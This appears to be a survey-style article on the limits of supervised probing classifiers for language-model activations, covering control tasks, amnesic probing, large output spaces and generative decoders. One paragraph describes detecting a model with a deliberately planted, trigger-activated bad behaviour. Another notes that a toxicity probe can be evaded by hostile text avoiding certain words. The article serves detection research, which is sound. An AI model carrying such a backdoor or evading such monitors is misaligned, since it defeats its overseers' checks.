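# Limits of supervised probing classifiers when the set of possible answers is large

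## Activations, probing classifiers and the set of possible answers

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a statement. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, those numbers carry information about the property. Probes are probably the most common tool for finding out what a language model represents internally. However, each probe predicts only one property, which researchers must choose in advance, and it can only pick from a list of values they have written down.

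*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words in many language systems. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the "linear classifier probe" to compare the layers of a network, and found that the classes were easier to separate in deeper layers.

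### Where the numbers come from

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, those vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so for every layer

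new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this description. At any layer, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, writes out the sum this way.

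An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream, but they also use other places, such as the output of a single attention part. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use because it is easy to work with, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each residual-stream vector, so a twenty-token sentence yields 240 activations. None of the 768 numbers has to mean anything by itself. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction in the space. People can't interpret the vector just by looking at it, so they need some kind of readout to turn it into something they can use.

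### Training a probe

To train a probing classifier, researchers run the target model, the network under study, on a set of inputs and store an activation z for each one. They give each input a label y, the correct value of the property being probed. They then fit a classifier p(y | z), which assigns a probability to every possible value given the activation, by adjusting the classifier's weights until the correct labels get high probability. Finally, they measure its accuracy on inputs that were not used for fitting.

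The simplest classifier is the linear probe:

p(y | z) = softmax(Wz + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible value of the property, and b holds one extra number per value. Multiplying a row by the activation and adding the extra number gives that value a score, which is just a weighted sum. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two values only the difference between the two scores matters, and if one leaves out b the formula shrinks to

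p(positive | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·z)),

where w is the difference between the two rows. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted this two-value formula in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They generated toy film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling the slots with two positive words or two negative ones. They used 55 adjectives for training and 30 for testing. For each review, they took the residual-stream activation at the adjective, labelled it positive or negative, and fitted w. They then tested the direction on ordinary web text in GPT-2 small. Among tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% along this direction, the sign matched GPT-4's positive or negative label 89% of the time. This is a decent result for a direction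 fitted on one slot in one sentence template, though the test was lenient because it counted only extreme tokens and GPT-4's labels got at most a brief human check.

High probe accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activation, not that the target model uses it. Later layers may not use the information, and a flexible enough probe may have learned part of the task by itself. Control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels, are designed to detect this second problem.

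### How many answers there are

The output space of a readout is the set of all answers it can give. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use the term for the finite set of outputs from which a probe picks, such as the 45 word classes of a standard English corpus. Output spaces differ in size by an absurd amount:

| Question about the activation | Possible answers | How many |
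|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive or negative? | positive, negative | 2 |
| Which emotion does the text express? | joy, sadness, anger, fear, love, surprise | 6 |
| Which class does the word belong to? | noun, plural noun, verb and so on | 45 |
| Which token comes next? | the vocabulary of GPT-2 | about 50,000 |
| Which ten tokens did the model read? | every string of ten tokens | about 10⁴⁷ |

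The last row covers only texts of length ten. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and the set of all sentences has no natural limit.

Some properties do not fit neatly into the table. Hewitt and Liang also probe for each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. The answer is a position in the sentence, so there are as many possible answers as words. Other properties are quantities, such as a distance or a date. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe need not be a classifier, since the property need not come in categories. For a quantity, the linear probe drops the softmax and outputs the weighted sum. A number on a continuous scale has infinitely many possible values but needs only one row of weights, so a large output space is a problem only when the answers have no such order for the probe to use.

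### What the researcher has to decide

Before training a probing classifier, a researcher has to choose a property, a set of values for it, and a set of inputs to label. These choices are worth distinguishing because a method can remove the need for one without removing the need for the others.

A researcher must decide which property to look for, such as sentiment, before training a probe. A sentiment probe will never reveal that the activation also encodes the writer's nationality. *Beyond Decodability* reverses the probe by using a model that predicts the activation from the properties, but this doesn't help because the researcher still has to choose the properties.

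Even for a property as plain as sentiment, researchers must choose which values to allow. Tigges and colleagues allowed two, positive and negative. They then sorted tokens from web text along a sentiment direction and had GPT-4 label samples as positive, neutral or negative. The samples at the two ends were labeled positive and negative, as expected, but those in the wide middle were mostly neutral. A two-value probe has no label for neutral words. At best it gives them a probability near one half, which can't be distinguished from uncertainty between positive and negative.

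Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed the same models with a short list of labels and a slightly longer one. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear probe on the last token's activation reached 95% accuracy with two labels (positive and negative film reviews) and 69% with six emotions. Most of this gap has causes other than the longer list. The two figures come from different datasets, and guessing evenly among six labels would score 17%, compared with 50% for two. When the researchers instead gave the probe a summary of the activations at all positions (their mean, maximum and minimum), six-way accuracy rose to 87% and two-way accuracy only to 96%, which suggests that the last token's activation alone was a poor basis for classifying emotion. That best six-way result also came from the very first layer, where activations probably hold little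 beyond the words themselves, so much of the accuracy may come from emotion words in the text.

A probe also needs a labelling function, a rule that gives every input its value. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can take substantial human effort for a single concept. Techniques that do without ordinary labels don't avoid this work entirely. Contrast-consistent search, for example, looks for a direction that separates true from false statements by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to be consistent. It still depends on a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

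The form of the inputs affects what a probe finds. Tigges and colleagues tested their sentiment direction by intervening in the model Pythia-1.4b. They replaced the part of an activation that lies along the direction with the value from an input of the opposite sentiment, then counted how often the model's own prediction flipped. It flipped 86% of the time on template reviews with unseen adjectives, but only 17% of the time on phrases from real reviews. The template does not account for the whole gap, because real reviews are messier and even a direction optimised for this kind of intervention reached only 54% on them. Still, testing only on the template would have greatly overstated how well the direction works. Belinkov writes probing performance more generally as a function of the probe, the target model and the data used to train each, so an accuracy figure describes that whole combination.

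The choice of layer and position also matters, as the emotion result shows, but this is true of every method that reads activations, whatever form its answers take.

### Producing an answer in place of picking one

The opposite approach is the generative readout, in which a model called the decoder produces a sequence from an activation instead of choosing from a list. Some decoders generate possible inputs, meaning texts that would have led the target model to a similar activation. Others, called verbalisers, generate natural language about the activation. LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues describe, for example, takes an activation and a plain-English question and generates an answer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) does this without training a new decoder, by inserting the activation into a different prompt and letting a language model continue from there.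 The output space of these methods is in effect every possible text, but the decoder never has to score all of it, because it generates one token at a time and chooses each from its vocabulary. This can help with tasks like the one in *PRISM* (2026), which aims to recover the full set of instructions a language model is working under. Those instructions may come from the developer, the user, a document or an attacker, and no researcher could list every possible set in advance.

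### Two claims against probes

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) introduce a generative readout in *InversionView*. They write that supervised probes require the researcher to decide which information to probe for, and that the approach "does not scale when the space of possible outputs is very large". A few months earlier, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had similarly written that probing is hard to scale when there are many classes, or when nobody knows all the categories beforehand.

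Supervised probing has two difficulties, and either can arise without the other. Researchers have to choose what to look for, and the set of possible answers may be large. A sentiment probe has only two possible answers, but someone must first suspect that sentiment is worth looking for. Choosing to probe for the next token takes little guesswork, since it is well known that language models represent something about it, but there are about 50,000 possible answers.

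A remedy can also remove the need for a list of answers while still requiring the researcher to choose the property in advance. To find out whether the activation for a country contains its capital, Ghandeharioun and colleagues insert that activation at X in the prompt "The capital of X is". They need no list of capitals and no labelled examples, but they choose to look for capitals when they write the prompt. On twelve tasks of extracting common-sense and factual attributes, this method did significantly better than probing on six and about as well on five.

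The claim about choice is almost true by definition, since a supervised probe needs labels for some particular property. How much this limits the probe's usefulness is an open question. It may not matter to someone who already knows what to ask. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a deliberately planted bad behaviour, set off by a hidden trigger in the prompt. The experimenters computed a single direction from yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Position along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. They did not need a free-text answer. The limitation matters more to someone who does not know what is in the activation, because a probe for one property will not show them what else is there.

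The claim about scale is empirical, and it is vaguer because "very large" has no number attached. A linear probe needs another row of weights for every value on the list, and usually more labelled examples as well. But the last step of a language model is itself a linear classifier over its whole vocabulary. It multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row per token and applies a softmax. This classifier works because ordinary text supplies billions of correct next tokens without anyone having to label them. A list of 50,000 values therefore doesn't rule out a probe by itself, and whether the probe works depends at least as much on where the labels come from as on the length of the list.

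## Part-of-speech probes and the need to choose a property first

Researchers often probed for part of speech between about 2016 and 2019, when probing spread through language research. The probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Some words' tags depend on context ("run" is a noun in "a morning run" and a verb in "they run"), but most words take the same tag nearly every time. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe for these tags on ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers, an older design than the transformer. The probe reached 97.2% accuracy.

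A high score does not show that ELMo had learned some grammar. The tag mostly follows from the word, so a probe could also score well by recognising the word and remembering its usual tag. Because the probe outputs only tags, its accuracy cannot distinguish knowledge of grammar from anything else in the activation that helps to predict them, including word identity.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how far a probe could get by memorising. They went through the vocabulary and drew a random tag for every distinct word, or word type. "Dog" might get the tag for past-tense verbs, and it would then keep that tag in every sentence, whatever its role there. Next they trained a probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random tags, and measured its accuracy on held-out sentences. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up. A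 probe can only get them right by identifying the word from its activation and remembering the tag that goes with it. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

They compared linear probes with MLP probes, which put one or more nonlinear hidden layers between the activation and the answer. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent:

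| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes were practically tied on the real tags. The large MLP still got 92.8% on the random tags, so its high score on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and made memorising much harder. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't help this probe. The large MLP also often mistagged words in names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, perhaps because the probe itself had combined "ends in -s" with "is a name". The linear probe made this mistake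 much less often.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained network stacked on ELMo's word vectors came close to the second layer in accuracy (96.3%) but was well below it in selectivity (20.6). Word identity is probably easier to read from the untrained network and the first layer, and the probes may have relied on it. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a post about the paper, notes that this reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better but does not settle it.

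Researchers still use control tasks. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran them on 25 models, from the 2018 transformer BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. They probed for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme, or base word (such as "walk" for "walked"). Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses selectivity as its main measure because linear probes can also exploit correlations with unrelated properties of words.

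Selectivity has its own problems. Li and Subramani found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for the lexeme, even in early layers where lexeme accuracy was high. They attributed the early accuracy to surface correlations. But a word's spelling nearly fixes its lexeme, so the real task and the control task are both lookups, and the difference should be small however well the model represents words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports selectivity below zero throughout training for two properties of sentence structure, because word identity is so easy to read from the residual stream that the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic question, whether success on random labels can be credited to the probe alone. Its probe, which works by prompting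 the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the same paper pointed the opposite way.

### Whether a stronger probe is a better one

Not everyone agreed that probes should be simple. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R:

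I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but any probe's average cross-entropy is at least that large. Subtracting this cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the activation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

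Under this definition, a model's activations can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the model computes them from the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues prove this, and add that under a mild assumption BERT's activations contain exactly as much. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that has computed the parts of speech from one that has only preserved the text. Hewitt compares this to training a classifier on a camera's photographs, which wouldn't lead anyone to say the camera had learned to classify images. Pimentel and colleagues concede that the field needs a definition of how easy information is to extract.

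They also proposed a control that compares the information in BERT's activations with the information in the word type alone. BERT's activations contained more information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. They concluded that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech and that probing for it is not very informative. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, then showed that this control and Hewitt and Liang's are equivalent up to irrelevant terms, and that the dichotomy that had been called false is valid.

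The choice of probe depends on the purpose of probing. Someone checking whether a speech model's activations leak the speaker's identity should train the strongest probe available, since an attacker would do the same. Someone studying what the target model has computed learns more from a weak probe, because a strong one may compute the property itself. Belinkov describes a compromise that scores a probe by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which penalizes both errors and complexity. Current work usually uses linear probes, with an MLP as a check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) follows this pattern on small models trained on artificial sequence tasks. Its control probes performed at chance, and its nonlinear probe didn't change the conclusion.

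### Decodable, used and dominant

Even a selective probe shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses such properties. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from the edited activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

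Part of speech seemed to matter a lot for word prediction. Deleting it cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%, while random deletion cut it to 56%. The starting figure is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, the loss was still under one point. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance for word prediction.

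The part-of-speech figure was exaggerated, however. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the deletion method needed 765 projections on a vector of 768 numbers. Random deletion on that scale did even more damage than deleting part of speech, so the comparison supported no conclusion. With LEACE, a more precise method that needed only 45 projections, word prediction fell from 94% to 71%, while random deletion left it at 94%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Deletion mostly harmed the prediction of function words such as determiners and conjunctions. They did not have the data to repeat the test for phrase boundaries.

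The negative result for phrase boundaries also needs careful interpretation. BERT may have used these boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. A model may also store the same information redundantly, so Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not establish that a model ignores a property.

High accuracy also doesn't mean that the property makes up a large part of the activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, a probe on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But when the researchers reconstructed the activations from known properties, leaving out the speech sounds hurt the reconstruction more than leaving out the speaker. The speaker was easier to decode but accounted for less of the activation. This ranking is only a rough guide because it depends on how much detail is used to describe each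 property.

A probe may also have found a different property that correlates with the chosen one, as word identity does with part of speech. The same reversed method can test for this. In BERT, adding grammatical features to word features improved the reconstruction, so word identity does not explain everything the grammar probes found there, although it accounts for more of the activation than grammar does.

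Newer probes have the same weakness. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a few early-layer features that respond to particular derogatory words. Such a probe may well miss hostile text that avoids those words. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), a probe predicted which capabilities a query requires. It got all three parts of the answer right for 94% of ordinary queries and 60% of queries with misleading wording. A classifier given only the words fell further, from 83% to 39%. This suggests that the probe relied partly on surface cues but also used other information.

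### Why a probe can fail

In early probing papers, researchers often took a low score to mean that the property was absent. Belinkov quotes the reasoning in a 2017 paper that if a classifier cannot predict a property from a sentence's vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not usefully. Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. A low score has at least three other possible explanations, which need to be ruled out first.

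The researcher may have picked the wrong layer. In Li and Subramani's Turkish data, a linear probe recovered the lexeme with about 95% accuracy at the start of the network and 25% at the end. Someone who tested only the last layer would have got a badly wrong idea of these models. (Part of the drop may come from the long list of lexemes, many of them rare, which makes the task harder than inflection to begin with.)

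The label set may divide the property differently from the way the model represents it. Linear probes on a model trained to play Othello failed when the labels were "black" and "white", but worked once researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

The probe may also be too weak. To find each word's grammatical parent, Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of activations with a single matrix and is the counterpart of a linear probe for this task. It reached 89.0%, while an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. The gap narrowed but did not close when they tuned both probes for selectivity, and they concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure. The MLPs were less selective here too, so with a stronger probe it is harder to tell whether a high score reflects information in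 the activations or what the probe learned in training.

### Properties nobody proposed

None of these precautions helps with a property that nobody thought to probe for. A part-of-speech probe, for example, returns one of its 45 tags even for an activation that mostly encodes the topic of the text. Belinkov counts this among the basic limits of the method. Researchers mostly probe for what existing datasets annotate, often only in English, and for what they already believe matters to the model's task, which can bias their conclusions. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, make the same criticism of probes for individual neurons.

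Belinkov mentions that Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) tried to loosen this restriction by having a probe learn its own clusters while predicting a given property. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others were categories that datasets don't usually annotate. With this method, researchers don't have to list the categories in advance, but they still have to supply the property that guides the clustering. Belinkov concludes that probes are mainly useful to people who already have expectations about which properties might be relevant.

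### The case for fixing the question first

Having to choose in advance has an advantage, which is that the result can turn out to be wrong. Hewitt starts from the kind of hunch that leads people to probe: that a model has developed a notion of some linguistic property and uses it. Nobody can test that directly. A probing experiment replaces it with a narrower claim, that the activations have features which

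- predict the property,
- are accessible to a specific kind of function, such as a linear one,
- when one trains it in a specific way on a specific dataset,
- and still predict the property on held-out examples,
- better than a baseline representation does.

The narrower claim can fail at several of these points, and much of the part-of-speech work documents such failures. Tests with random tags showed that the large MLP's score was weak evidence, and a random-deletion control showed the same for the first estimate of how much BERT depends on part of speech. The suspicion that grammar probes only read word identity was also specific enough to test, and it was false for BERT. All of these checks needed a defined property with known correct answers. A free-text description has no list of labels to randomise, so it is less obvious how to build a control task for one.

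Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the model. They ask for control-task baselines, the simplest probe that works, results across layers, not only the best one, and repeats with different random seeds and data splits. They think a probe can be enough by itself for detection, where one only needs to know whether some information is present.

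Part of speech was an unusually convenient property to probe because linguists had already tagged the roughly 40,000 sentences on which Hewitt and Liang trained their probes. For most concepts, someone has to produce the labels before training a probe.

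## Three-digit addition and the cost of a long list of answers

When the property being probed is the input itself, researchers know the correct label for every activation because they chose the input. The remaining difficulty is the number of possible answers. Huang and colleagues studied a case small enough to work through with numbers. They trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers from 100 to 999, in strings such as "362+405=767" that it reads one character at a time. Each activation has only 32 numbers, and the model's accuracy on held-out sums is 98%.

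Suppose a researcher wants a linear probe that reads the exact pair of numbers from the activation at the equals sign. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs, and each needs a row of 32 weights, so the probe has 25,920,000 weights (leaving out b). That is roughly a thousand times as many as the two layers of the target model, which have about 25,000. The weights take up only about 100 megabytes, though, and the training examples are a much bigger problem.

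Huang and colleagues split the pairs at random, 75% for training and 25% for testing. With the same split, the probe would train on 607,500 pairs, and each of the 202,500 held-out pairs would be a class it had never seen. The researcher can't fix this by collecting more examples, because the same pair always produces the same activation at the equals sign. An unseen pair is never the right answer during training, so fitting the probe only lowers the scores from that pair's row. The probe would score about 0% on held-out pairs even if the activation stored both numbers perfectly.

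Smaller lists avoid this:

| Linear readout | Possible answers | Weights | Training examples per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe for the exact pair | 810,000 | 25,920,000 | 1 or 0 |
| Two probes, one for each number | 1,800 | 57,600 | about 675 |
| Six probes, one for each digit | 58 | 1,856 | over 60,000 |

The two hundreds digits have nine possible values each and the other four digits have ten each, for a total of 58. A held-out pair is now a new combination of familiar digits. But the six probes assume that the model stores each digit separately. If an activation holds only the sum of the two tens digits, and that sum is 9, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, and even the best possible digit probe would be right only 10% of the time. Someone would have to think of probing for the sum instead. Huang and colleagues found that their model stores some digits separately and others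 only as a sum.

### How many examples a long list needs

A linear probe with K possible answers and d-dimensional activations has K·d weights. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe for the list of 810,000 pairs would need 3.3 billion weights.

Learning theory gives a similar result for the number of examples, based on the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many inputs a type of classifier can fit regardless of their labels. Suppose each input in a set has two different candidate answers. The classifiers "shatter" the set if, for every way of choosing one candidate per input, some setting of the weights produces exactly those choices. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set they can shatter. A good fit on such a set doesn't show how the classifier will do on new inputs, since it could have fitted the other candidates equally well.

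Liu and Li (2026), in *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors*, proved that for linear classifiers without b, and with no two rows identical, the dimension is exactly

d(K − 1) − 1

whenever d and K are at least 3. To show that it is at least this large, they place the rows of weights at the corners of a polytope and pick inputs for which exactly two neighbouring corners tie for the top score. Tiny changes to the weights can then break all the ties independently. For the exact-pair probe the dimension is 25,919,967, only 33 less than the number of weights. Adding the same 32-number vector to every row changes no comparison between scores, which accounts for 32 of the 33, and rescaling all the rows together accounts for the last.

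*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) relates the Natarajan dimension to the number of examples needed to guarantee an error rate within ε of the best this type of classifier can achieve, whatever the data look like. Up to logarithmic factors, that number is the dimension divided by ε², plus a term that grows only as 1/ε. The first term dominates when ε is small, so doubling the list of answers roughly doubles the data needed. This is a worst case, and real activations are often much easier to classify. But the addition task has only 810,000 different inputs, so the theory doesn't guarantee that there is enough data for it.

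Rare answers are a problem even when examples can repeat. If all K answers are equally common and a researcher draws K random examples, about 37% of the answers never come up. Getting that down to 1% takes about 4.6 times K examples. Words, names and topics are far from equally common, so the rare ones take many more examples to appear. A trained probe also has no row for answers added later, and Cohen and colleagues point out that many real lists keep growing as new products, restaurants and words appear.

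### What the scores can look like

The size of the activation also limits which scores the probe can produce. A table of the scores, with one row per input and one column per answer, is the product of the activations and the probe's weights, so its rank is at most d, as *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) pointed out for language models. In the exact-pair probe, 32 numbers determine all 810,000 scores for each input, and most patterns of scores can never occur. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) adds that some rankings become impossible and that an answer may never score highest for any input, though the latter is rare in practice.

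This limit is weaker than it looks. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the right answer a probability as close to 1 as desired, however long the list. For example, if the rows of weights are spaced evenly around a circle, each row scores highest for an activation pointing in its direction. With 810,000 rows, though, the top two scores would differ by about three parts in a hundred billion, so the weights would have to be enormous to give the right answer most of the probability. The limit matters more when the right output is a particular spread of probability over many answers rather than a single answer.

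### A thousand yes/no probes

Researchers could instead train a separate yes/no probe for every answer, but this still takes K·d weights and doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. In *Multiclass Learning Approaches*, Daniely, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) found that K linear yes/no classifiers and one joint linear classifier both need on the order of d·K examples in the worst case, and that the best joint classifier is never less accurate than the best set of separate ones.

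They also analysed trees of yes/no questions. Twenty questions can identify one of 810,000 pairs, but every branching point has its own weights, so the tree again needs about d·K data. If K is much larger than d and the answers are placed on the branches in random order, the tree will probably be wrong about half the time even with the best weights.

Yes/no probes are more useful when several answers can be true at once, as with concepts in a text. A researcher can also add a concept without retraining the other probes. However, false alarms add up. If 1,000 probes each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, an input that contains none of the concepts sets off ten of them on average, whether or not the probes tend to make mistakes together. If one concept is present and its probe detects it, the other probes still produce about ten false alarms on average.

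Reducing the combined rate to one false alarm per hundred clean inputs would require each probe to have a false alarm rate of 0.001%. Stricter thresholds can achieve this, but the probes would then miss more real cases. To be 95% confident that a probe meets this rate, one would have to test it on about 300,000 clean examples without a single false alarm.

There is also a limit on which combinations of alarms can occur. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, use a 1965 formula by Cover for n yes/no classifiers that share a d-dimensional input. If the classifiers have no offset and their weights are in general position, the number of possible on/off patterns is

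2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n−1. With three classifiers and two dimensions, this gives 6 of the 8 patterns. A thousand probes on the 32-dimensional addition model could produce about 10⁵⁹ of 10³⁰¹ patterns. On GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, the same thousand could produce nearly all of them, so this limit matters only when the probes greatly outnumber the dimensions.

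This problem occurs in practice. Grivas and colleagues trained a classifier with 8,921 medical codes and 50 dimensions on clinical reports. One test report had seven codes that the classifier could not output together for any input. They also show how to constrain the weights so that every combination of up to k active labels is possible with 2k + 1 dimensions.

### What one more concept costs

Each new probe also needs its own labels. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) created labels for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, to use as sentence templates for any concept. For each concept, they wrote a definition and had GPT-4o rewrite templates twice, once with the concept and once without. In one template, a woman says she wants the girls to understand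 something. In the version with ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and in the version without it, a woman says her followers need to see something. Because both versions follow the same template, a probe should not be able to infer the label from sentence structure.

GPT-4o didn't always produce what the prompt asked for, so the researchers used it to relabel every example. They labelled 360 to 600 examples per concept by hand and refined the labelling prompt until it was over 90% accurate on them. They then kept only the pairs whose two labels differed, which left from 8,296 examples for investigation to 15,350 for envy.

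The ambition probe reached about 90% accuracy on Llama-3-8B. It had 4,096 weights and trained on about 8,300 examples, while the worst-case formula, applied literally with an ε of 0.1, would require some 400,000. Real concepts can therefore be much easier to learn than the theory guarantees. Part of the reason may be that the words themselves carry much of the information, since a probe on the average of the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 87%. Abdelwahab and colleagues also caution that one model with one prompt wrote both the training and the test examples, and that the hand labels came from students, who had to judge some subjective cases.

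An accuracy of 90% is also too low for running a thousand probes at once. If each probe is equally accurate on positive and negative examples, its false-alarm rate is about 10%, so a thousand probes would raise around 100 false alarms on every clean input. The rate might be lower on ordinary text, because these negative examples were designed to resemble the positive ones.

Abdelwahab and colleagues used the same datasets to train probes on seven models, so the amount of labelling grows with the number of concepts, not the number of models. At the same rates, a thousand concepts would take a thousand written definitions, at least 360,000 hand labels and about 11 million generated examples. The researchers plan to automate dataset creation, which would make labelling much less work, but someone would still have to decide which thousand concepts to include.

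### Producing the answer one token at a time

A sequence decoder needs no row of weights for each complete answer. If the answer x consists of tokens x₁ to x_T and z is the activation, then

p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) · p(x₂ | x₁, z) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, z).

This is the chain rule of probability, which generative readouts rely on to produce text. It holds for any distribution, so using this factorisation requires no assumption about how the target model stores information. At each step, the decoder receives the activation and the tokens produced so far, and outputs probabilities for the next token. Each output is a path through a tree in which every branch is a token. The decoder uses the same weights at every branching point, unlike in the trees of yes/no questions.

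GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, too many for any probe to have a row for each. A decoder instead chooses among the 50,257 tokens twenty times, computing about a million scores in total. Its output layer is the same size for twenty tokens as for one.

The decoder can also produce an answer that never appeared in its training data, provided it has learned how the parts fit together. Six digit probes can do this too, as can probes for the separate squares of a game board, but each probe predicts its part independently of the others. For the activation that holds only the fact that the tens digits add up to 9, two ideal digit probes would each give every digit a probability of 10%. Multiplying their outputs gives 1% to each of 100 combinations, 90 of which are impossible. A decoder that has produced a 7 for the first tens digit can put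 all its probability on 2 for the second, without anyone having to specify that the sum matters.

De Cao, Izacard and colleagues made the same switch outside interpretability in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020). Their task was to decide which Wikipedia page a name in a text refers to. A classifier that stores a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of about 6 million pages needs around 24 gigabytes for the vectors alone. Their system, GENRE, instead generates the page's title token by token, and titles average only six tokens. It used about a twentieth of the memory of comparable systems, and its average score on six test sets was 88.8, compared with 88.0 for the best earlier system. Adding a new page only requires adding its title to the list of permitted titles.

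When De Cao and colleagues stopped restricting GENRE to its list of valid titles, the average fell to 79.6. A model with an open output space can generate answers that don't exist, and a known list is a good way to rule them out. GENRE keeps the list but doesn't need separate weights for each entry.

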